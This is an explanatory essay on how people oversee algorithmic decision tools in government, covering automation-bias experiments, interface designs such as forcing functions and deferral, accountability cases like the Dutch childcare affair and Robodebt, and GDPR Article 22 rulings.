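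Another version turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people were deciding whether checking was worth the effort.

In these mazes, however, the explanation for a wrong suggestion always showed a route through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the mistake. Few real explanations make errors this easy to see. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. The two results are compatible if an explanation can be easy to understand but hard to check. A clinician may understand why a model recommends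 a drug and still be unable to tell whether the recommendation is right.

A chart showing that "address history" contributed 31 points to the score is easy for the caseworker to read but gives him nothing to verify. A link to the suspicious deposit, with the payer's name, would let him find out within a minute that it came from an insurer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But the dermatologists who used CORA often gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

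### Making operators think first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca and her colleagues adapted three for AI advice. In the first, the operator decides before seeing the advice and may then change her answer. In the second, the advice appears only after a 30-second wait. In the third, it appears only if she clicks a button.

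The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of the questions. The table shows how well participants identified that ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
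| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No advice | 64% | 48% |

When the AI got a question wrong, forcing functions made people 16 percentage points less likely to follow its advice (0.36 standard deviations) and 19 points more likely to answer correctly (0.66 standard deviations). But people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly.

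Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have lost on other questions nearly all they gained on those. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, they chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without. A benefits office might still accept this trade-off, for example if wrongly withholding a payment does far more harm than missing an overpayment, but it shouldn't expect fewer mistakes in total.

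Participants rated the designs with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for designs without them). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. More importantly, people who trusted and liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A deployer that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer could therefore pick the one with which they perform worst when the AI is wrong.

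The benefits may also be unequal. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On questions that the AI got wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants with a high need for cognition. Among those with a low need for cognition, the share went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved about equally at identifying the ingredient to remove, so the inequality appeared only when the replacement was counted too.

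Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Perhaps writing down an unaided answer first helps less when people have little idea of the answer, and they have less idea about violence than about ingredients.

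The meal experiment also took only 15 minutes on average, too short to show how people would respond over months of use. A caseworker who faces a 30-second delay on every claim may read the file during it at first, but after a few months he may answer email instead. Over 1,000 claims, the delays would add up to more than eight hours. Making a real first judgement on every claim would take far longer, because he would have to do most of the work the tool was supposed to save. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce performance.

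Deciding first can also make people stubborn, as the clinicians reading MRI scans were. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), written for the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, reviews research on how people respond to algorithmic advice. Barot favours letting operators form an independent judgement, but thinks it helps mainly when their opinion isn't yet fixed. This suggests asking the caseworker for a provisional view and his main reason for it before he sees the score, and for the formal decision afterwards.

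### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It should be right on about 90% of the claims for which it reports 90% confidence. A provider can test this by grouping past claims by reported confidence and counting the correct results in each group. If the tool was right on only 70% of the claims in the 90% group, it is overconfident, and the provider can adjust the reported figures to fit the results.

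A calibrated tool can still be useless for deciding which claims to check. If it gets 90% of claims right and reports 90% confidence on every one, its confidence figures are accurate but don't distinguish doubtful claims from clear ones. A tool can also be overconfident about self-employed claimants and underconfident about everyone else, yet look calibrated overall because the two errors cancel out. The provider therefore has to test calibration separately for each group that matters.

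Even accurate confidence figures may not change what operators do. In the meal experiment, one version of the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but participants did not do significantly better with it than with an explanation alone. A figure such as "60% confident" is hard to act on when the screen still recommends an answer and other cases are waiting.

### Passing hard cases to a person

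An organisation can instead use the tool's confidence to decide who handles each case. The tool settles the cases it is good at and *defers* the others to an operator, ideally without showing her a recommendation that could sway her. The usual rule compares the expected errors:

defer the case if: operator's expected error + cost of review < tool's expected error

To combine the review workload with the error rate, the office has to express both in the same unit. Suppose it is willing to do 20 reviews to prevent one wrong decision. Each review then counts as 0.05 of a wrong decision, so reviewing every claim once adds the equivalent of five percentage points to the error rate. The figures below are for 1,000 invented claims.

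| Tool's confidence | Claims | Tool's error rate | Operator's error rate | Operator's error plus review cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 2% | 10% | 15% | The tool |
| Medium | 200 | 15% | 12% | 17% | The tool |
| Low | 100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | The operator |

The tool alone would make 84 mistakes and the operator alone 114. With this division they make 64 (14 + 30 + 20), and the operator reviews only a tenth of the claims. Sending her the medium-confidence claims as well would reduce the total to 58, but she would have to review 200 more claims to prevent six mistakes.

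More human review could also backfire. Suppose the operator has time to review 100 claims properly and the office sends her 300. If hurrying raises her error rate to 16% on the medium-confidence claims and 30% on the others, total errors rise to 76, more than before the office asked for more human review. Applying the rule one claim at a time doesn't account for this, because each extra claim leaves less time for the others in the queue. Waiting also harms claimants, especially those whose rent is due.

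If overload pushed the operator's error rate on the low-confidence claims above 35%, those claims would go back to the tool under the rule, even though the tool gets 40% of them wrong. That would show that the office has too few staff to use the tool on such claims, not that the claims should be automated. The office might do better to pay these claims provisionally and check them later.

The rule also requires the office to estimate the operator's error rate, but the office may not know the right answers to past claims, including those it paid and never looked at again. And in the example, nobody reviews the 14 mistakes that the tool makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to recognise situations they can't handle, and cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A fraud model could likewise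 assign high confidence to its output for a kind of household absent from its training data.

Barot sees deferral as a way to avoid misplaced trust, since each case has a single decision-maker, but she doubts that it meets European legal requirements without further layers of human involvement. Deferral also makes the work harder for operators, who receive only the doubtful claims and rarely see an ordinary one. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks.

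### Planted errors and second readers

Operators stop looking for mistakes when they almost never find one. In airport-style X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection counters this by inserting fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times. The software immediately shows the screener whether she caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for other kinds of oversight, but gives no figures on how much it improves the detection of real threats.

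A benefits office could similarly plant invented claims with wrong scores. In the earlier example, where one in 50 high scores was wrong, adding one planted claim to every 50 real ones would cut the checking time needed to find a mistake from 25 hours to about 13.

Planted errors would also let the office measure how often staff follow wrong advice, because it knows the right answer to a claim that it invented. It would need many planted errors to judge an individual, though. If a caseworker caught 12 out of 20, his true detection rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. The results would be more useful for assessing the whole office or comparing two versions of a screen.

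The invented claims have to be convincing, or staff will learn to recognise them and go on missing real mistakes. Reviewing them also takes time away from real claimants. If managers use the results to discipline people, caseworkers may protect themselves by querying far more scores, including correct ones. The office should therefore also plant correct scores in unusual-looking claims, so that it can measure under-reliance.

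A second reviewer may catch mistakes the first one missed. The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, and parallel review, where both judge the case without knowing the other's view. Sequential review takes less effort, but the second reviewer may defer to the first as the first deferred to the tool. Skitka's students made about as many errors in pairs as alone, so adding a second person doesn't always reduce errors.

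Barot describes a version in which the human and the AI judge the case independently and a third person resolves any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the operator alone gets 800 right, the aid gets 900 right, and they disagree on 260. If the third person chose correctly in 80% of those disagreements, the office would make 928 correct decisions, compared with 896 when the operator settled them himself.

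The third person must choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements for the arrangement to be more accurate than the aid alone. She never sees the 20 claims that both the operator and the aid get wrong. The main drawback is the expense, because the operator has to judge every claim without help and the office also has to pay a third person. The expense may be reasonable for decisions about custody or cancer, but the extra work would defeat the purpose of a tool bought to save time.

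### Time, training and feedback

Any measure that relies on operators thinking also relies on their having time to do so. Barot notes that very short deliberation leads to decisions that closely follow the algorithm, although the pathologists working under a time limit became less accurate without following wrong advice more often. The time needed also depends on the question. In an EDPS example, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. A single target for reviews per hour will therefore allow too little time for some cases and more than necessary for others.

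Limiting caseloads is the most direct remedy and is easy for outsiders to check, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. The Polish employment service and Robodebt suggest that review fails when staff have no time for it, but neither case shows that staff with more time would have caught the errors. The bonus in the maze experiment suggests that staff also need a reason to check, so if an office halves caseloads but still rewards speed, they may make the same decisions faster.

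*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Beforehand, some received only general information about the dashboard, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who were told about errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not.

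Participants who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. This correlation may not be causal, since more conscientious people may both check more and choose better. Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard condensed the information, and they recommend showing operators less condensed data. In the benefits office, that would mean showing the deposits and dates as well as the 87.

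The result about responsibility should worry organisations that rely on a line such as "the final decision is yours". It costs nothing to add and makes the operator easier to blame, but in this experiment it didn't make her look harder. (Matschak and colleagues nevertheless suggest such a line as a safeguard, without having tested it.)

Explaining why an aid might fail can also make people trust it more, as it did in the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, perhaps because the aid's mistakes then seemed understandable. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real cases in which the system failed and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. A caseworker would probably learn more from ten claims that the tool scored wrongly than from a lecture on its limitations. But training only helps if people still apply it when they make a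 decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which interventions at the time of the decision improved accuracy more than courses did. The physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less well after receiving flawed advice.

Operators also need to learn what happened after they disagreed with the tool, because they see only some kinds of mistake in their ordinary work. An office could correct this by investigating a random sample of both overrides and accepted scores, then telling its caseworkers the results.

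*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and felt cut off from the students and each other.

The researchers then added a filter to the interface that let tutors look for particular kinds of conversation, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing function that gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. This was understandable, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments first and used them only once to update the assistant. The researchers concluded that an interface can't make overseers feel their work matters when it has no visible effect on the system or the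 people it serves.

The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and eight tutors are too few to compare groups. It does show problems that a 15-minute experiment would miss. A filter that keeps reviewers interested could also lead them to the same kinds of conversation every week, so an organisation that adopts one should probably still select some cases at random.

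### Evidence from real workplaces

The MASAI trial provides the best field evidence for letting a tool direct human attention. The software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists found more cancers with much less reading. A person still looked at every case, unlike in the benefits example. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing.

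Planted threats are an established technique in security screening. Studies of medical diagnosis offer some support for checklists and pauses, though most of them did not involve AI. The evidence on explanations and on forcing functions applied to AI advice comes largely from online participants who had no real claimants or patients to consider and no manager to answer to. This evidence is a reasonable basis for choosing what to try in a workplace, but it does not show that an interface that worked for half an hour will keep working for a year.

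Some promising combinations of measures seem to be untested. An office could ask for a first opinion only on claims where the tool is unsure, which would avoid most of the extra work but do nothing about the tool's confident mistakes. It could add the planted errors to find out how many of those mistakes caseworkers miss. It could also randomly assign caseworkers to review 20 or 40 claims a day, then compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many correct scores it rejected. The comparison would show managers how an extra ten minutes per claim affects reviews, which they now have to guess when they set caseloads.

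## Who answers for a decision made with a tool's advice

The managers who set caseloads seldom sign the resulting decisions. If a caseworker follows a tool's score of 87 and withholds an honest claimant's rent money, his name is on the letter. But a manager gave him 40 claims that day, a director bought the tool, and the software firm's analysts knew it was unreliable for self-employed people. Any of them could have prevented the mistake, and each can plausibly blame another.

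### Answering to someone

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than open and well-intentioned, and it lets us check whether anyone is accountable at all.

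Bovens counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, as well as formal penalties. He also includes ombudsmen, who in many countries can't punish anyone but whose findings a parliament can act on. Some consequence has to be possible, though, or the actor is only supplying information. If the benefits office published its tool's error rate, that would help a forum that wanted to ask about it, but would not make the office accountable.

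An accountability forum can also look complete but lack the power to change how a tool is used. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded by asking for non-disclosure agreements.

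Bovens distinguishes five types of forum. The questions in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of forum | What it might ask about the fraud score | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Political, such as parliament | Why did the minister approve this tool? | The minister resigns |
| Legal, such as a court | Did the law allow the office to hold this payment? | The office pays, perhaps with damages |
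| Administrative, such as an auditor | Did anyone test the score before using it? | A critical report that parliament can act on |
| Professional, such as a disciplinary tribunal | Did this person meet the standards of the profession? | Loss of the right to practise |
| Social, such as a claimants' group | Why does the tool flag our district so often? | Usually only bad publicity |

An office can satisfy one forum but not another. For example, an auditor might find the tool good value for money while a court finds it unlawful.

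### Many hands

It is often hard to establish who should appear before the forum, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Policies pass through committees and several officials, and people leave before their ideas take effect or fail. An organisation's conduct then results from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A fraud tool adds more people who may have to answer for a decision, including the software firm and perhaps someone who chose a threshold of 80 for a pilot project three years ago.

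Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the *organisation* responsible. This is usually best for the claimant, because she needs her money and doesn't have to prove which official was at fault. But a public agency pays damages with taxpayers' money, and everyone who made the mistake may keep their job. The forum can instead start *at the top*, so that the minister takes the blame and deals with subordinates internally. It can hold *every member* responsible, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as a cabinet. Or it can judge *each person* by their own contribution.

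Holding each person responsible for their own part in the decision seems fairest, but it depends on records of what each person did. In a benefits office, for example, the software has probably logged exactly when the caseworker clicked "hold payment". There may be no record of why the director accepted the tool's error rate, or why the manager thought 40 claims a day was reasonable. An investigator who follows the records will therefore find the caseworker first.

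### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a human operator may be blamed despite having had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and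 chose not to shut down the reactor.

In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost control after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. At the most extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots.

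Elish objects that the rules can blame only the human operator, though she doesn't claim that these operators made no mistakes. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and computer, so when that interaction causes an accident, only the pilot can be found at fault.

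She expected self-driving cars to produce the same pattern. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was running. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, but a person who is partly at fault can also end up taking blame that belongs to others.

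These few famous accidents were chosen because they illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a sudden, highly publicised accident. Wrongly held benefits are more like the Therac-25 case, because the harm is spread over many people and comes to light slowly.

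Operators can also be blamed for errors they had no time to check for. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such errors as automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only seconds approving targets suggested by a system called Lavender. If the analysts couldn't have verified the targets in that time, Jovchevski and colleagues consider the resulting deaths cases of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. That moves the question of responsibility from the analysts to whoever decided how the system would be used.

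### How responsible overseers feel

Operators may also stop feeling responsible for decisions officially attributed to them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, for example in bad weather, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

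Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also thought they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less. They decided faster and made better choices because the AI had left them only the right one. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to felt responsibility or accuracy.

According to the abstract, participants' judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the detailed results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Judgements of the AI's developer did not differ. The participants were not trained overseers, and the drone crash was not real.

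Given the result for two options, an employer could be tempted to add a second button even if pressing it solves nothing, since it may be enough to make staff feel that the decision is theirs. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". In the last round of their study, participants with several options still felt more responsible, although nothing they selected could have saved the drone. A caseworker may similarly blame himself for a wrong decision that he had no time to prevent.

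### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch Tax Administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff could not see why an application had scored highly, so they had nothing specific to verify and no good way to notice that nationality had contributed.

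But the model only helped to select files, and a perfectly fair model would only have sent different families into the same process. Much of the damage came from what officials did next. They read the law as requiring them to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a parent's failure to pay part of her own contribution, so some families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, without needing a score, because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare.

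Parents complained, and both the National Ombudsman and the highest administrative court could question the Tax Administration. The ombudsman recommended compensation for one group in 2017 but could not force the Tax Administration to pay, and those parents waited about two more years for the money. The court accepted the Tax Administration's all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

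The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch cabinet expressed deep shame, called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government, and resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because Dutch law does not let them prosecute the state. Bovens had pointed out in 2007 that most European countries protected their public bodies in this way. The data protection authority, itself a public body, fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality.

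A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more generally, reported in February 2024. Its members then answered written questions from another committee and corrected part of their own report (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). The outgoing cabinet left the substantive reply to its successor, which responded in December (Dutch cabinet, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024). In March 2026 a parliamentary committee had to remind ministers of their promise to report every year on the recommendations (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*). A forum may have to keep asking for years after a resignation to find out whether anything has changed.

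### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, divided the annual income in a person's tax record by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The calculation assigned A$1,000 of income to each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. She then had to disprove this, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. If she couldn't, the department could demand repayment.

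Explaining the algorithm better would not have prevented the harm, because anyone with a calculator could have found the flaw. Staff could see that the woman's reported income differed from the average, and they could have seen why if their targets had left them time to look. But neither staff nor recipients could see the internal legal advice that officials had received in 2014, which cast doubt on averaging income in this way without a change in the law.

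Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in the tribunal's upper division, which would have published its decisions. It accepted the rulings in individual cases and kept sending notices to other recipients. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question and judge the department about one person's debt, but its rulings had no consequences for the scheme. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case that a recipient brought to the Federal Court.

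A judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and criticised ministers, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings against him. In 2024 the public service watchdog found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. Two of them were department heads who had already left, so most of its penalties could not be applied to them. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

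For years, the parents and benefit recipients in both affairs bore the consequences of the failure, and the authorities treated them as debtors or cheats. Caseworkers were not the main crumple zone. Elish's concept is about operators, but the person closest to a bad decision may be the one it concerns, who has even less control than an operator.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a sufficient safeguard. His argument has three steps:

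1. People can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.
2. These policies therefore make flawed tools seem acceptable, and they shift blame from the agencies and firms behind the tools to frontline staff.
3. So an agency should first have to show that a tool is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and the public should be able to review that case before the agency adopts the tool.

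Experiments on radiologists, recruiters and others give the first step a lot of support, though they support nothing stronger than "can't reliably". Another case comes from Durham, in the north of England, where police used a tool called HART to assess whether suspects would reoffend and left the final decision to officers. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed its recommendations, though agreement alone is weak evidence of over-reliance.

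The second step is harder to prove because it depends on what governments would have done if they couldn't have promised human review. In some cases they might have abandoned the tool. But Australia's government promoted Robodebt largely for the savings from automating checks, so a promise of review probably did little to win support for it. The part about blame fits the accidents Elish describes better than either benefits affair, where investigators did eventually look at ministers and senior officials.

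An obvious reply to Green is that imperfect review still catches some errors. The operator in the earlier example of 1,000 claims caught 32 of the aid's mistakes but rejected correct advice 36 times. The office should still keep him as a reviewer if some of the 32 mistakes affected families about to lose their homes and most of the 36 wrong rejections led to small overpayments.

A reviewer can also show mercy. They can see that a mother missed a deadline because her child was in hospital, a fact no designer put into the model. This is probably the best reason to keep a person involved, but reviewers can show mercy only if the rules give them some discretion. Dutch officials who thought the law required them to reclaim everything had little room for it, however well they understood a family's situation.

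Green's conclusion largely survives both replies. They succeed against full automation, which he doesn't propose. If the agency can't show that the tool and its oversight work, it can go back to caseworkers without a tool, who can still consider context. To succeed against his argument, the replies would need evidence that caseworkers do better with a poor tool than without one.

Requiring proof also has problems. Swedish researchers could test AI-supported breast screening on more than 100,000 women, but a town council with 2,000 housing claims can't run a trial that large. Unaided caseworkers also make mistakes and have prejudices, yet nobody requires proof that they do the job well. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence where a wrong decision does more harm, and to accept a smaller test with planted errors elsewhere. An agency would also have to repeat the test as staff got used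 to the tool.

A caseworker with an hour's training is better than no safeguard if the agency will automate anyway. But if parliament approves a bad tool because a caseworker will check its decisions, claimants might be safer if nobody had offered that safeguard.

### Logs, registers, audits and lawsuits

A forum can question an agency only if it can find out what happened. A useful *decision log* would record the score, the version of the tool, what the caseworker had on his screen, how long he had the file open, and what he decided and why. But a log that covers only the caseworker makes him the easiest person to blame. The office should also record management decisions, including who set the threshold at 80, who raised the daily caseload and what warnings they had received. In Robodebt, a record that someone had doubted the scheme's legality in 2014 proved more important than any record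 of a clerk's actions.

Before using a tool, an agency can write an *impact assessment* that states whom the tool could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. Outsiders can then learn from a *public register* that the tool exists. The Netherlands has had a national register of government algorithms since December 2022, partly because of the benefits affair. But in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the register. It also found that the agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

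Even complete registers may have few readers. Bovens describes a similar case in Dutch and British education, where inspectors publish reports on individual schools. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. A register might work the same way if officials expect a journalist or a claimant's lawyer could look them up.

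Independent audits can reveal more because the auditor tests the tool instead of relying on the agency's description. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements. Audits that companies commission for themselves are less reliable. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found these audits on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

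*Civil liability* is the only instrument that directly compensates people who were harmed. Robodebt recipients settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. After the royal commission uncovered more evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The inquiry helped the claimants, who could not have obtained much of that evidence alone.

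Suing the software firm is harder. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a claimant's rent money alone. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In most cases the claimant would have to sue the benefits office, which could then try to recover its costs from the firm. Whether it succeeds depends on its contract with the firm, which the claimant has not seen.

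## When the law counts a decision as made by a human

If a claimant takes the benefits office to court over her rent money, her rights may depend on what the caseworker did before he clicked "hold payment". If he only passed on the score of 87, European data protection law treats the decision as automated, and the office needs specific legal grounds for it. The office doesn't need those grounds if he weighed the score against her file, because the law then counts the decision as human, even though the result is the same.

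### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of an online credit application being refused automatically and recruitment without human intervention. Withholding housing support would almost certainly qualify too. The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

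The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank might rely on the contract exception for an instant loan. The benefits office has no contract with the claimant, and consent from someone who needs the money for her rent is hardly free, so the office would need a law that authorises the automation.

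Because these rules cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations can avoid them cheaply. Suppose a company makes 10,000 automated decisions a year and pays an employee to spend 30 seconds approving each one. For about 83 hours of work, which costs roughly two weeks' wages, the company can claim that a human decided every case.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, someone who routinely applies scores without influencing the result does not count as a decision-maker. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't specify how often a reviewer has to disagree or how long a review should take.

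Article 22 also gives little protection to a claimant whose caseworker reviewed her file honestly but badly. If he read the file but believed a wrong score, the decision counts as made by a human. Other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate, still apply.

### When the score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it didn't make decisions, because it only supplied scores to lenders.

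The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover several acts, including a calculation that someone else later uses. Otherwise the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, wouldn't have had to answer to the woman for a decision. The lender would have had to, but probably couldn't have explained the score.

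This test depends more on how much weight the score carries than on how diligent its recipient is. Even if a bank's loan officer has full formal power to overrule a SCHUFA score, the score may still count as the decision if she hardly ever does so. A nominal reviewer is therefore much less useful to the organisation.

The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score resembles the one in the judgment, but a lender that also considers income and existing debts, and refuses only half of these applicants, may not. If the score is accurate, even a loan officer who reviews every application properly will usually agree with it, so she might still appear to draw strongly on it.

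It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to an office that runs its own tool. The argument for applying it is that a score of 87 can determine the result just as much when the office produces it as when another company does. The argument against is that the gap the Court was worried about doesn't arise when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision. A court might then prefer to ask directly whether the caseworker's review was real.

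A score that counts as a decision can still be lawful, but only if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the German court to determine whether Germany's law on credit scoring provided a valid authorisation.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch data protection authority had less need for such distinctions when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions, because it found no human reviewer. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the decision was dated 17 August 2026. It became public on 21 August. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

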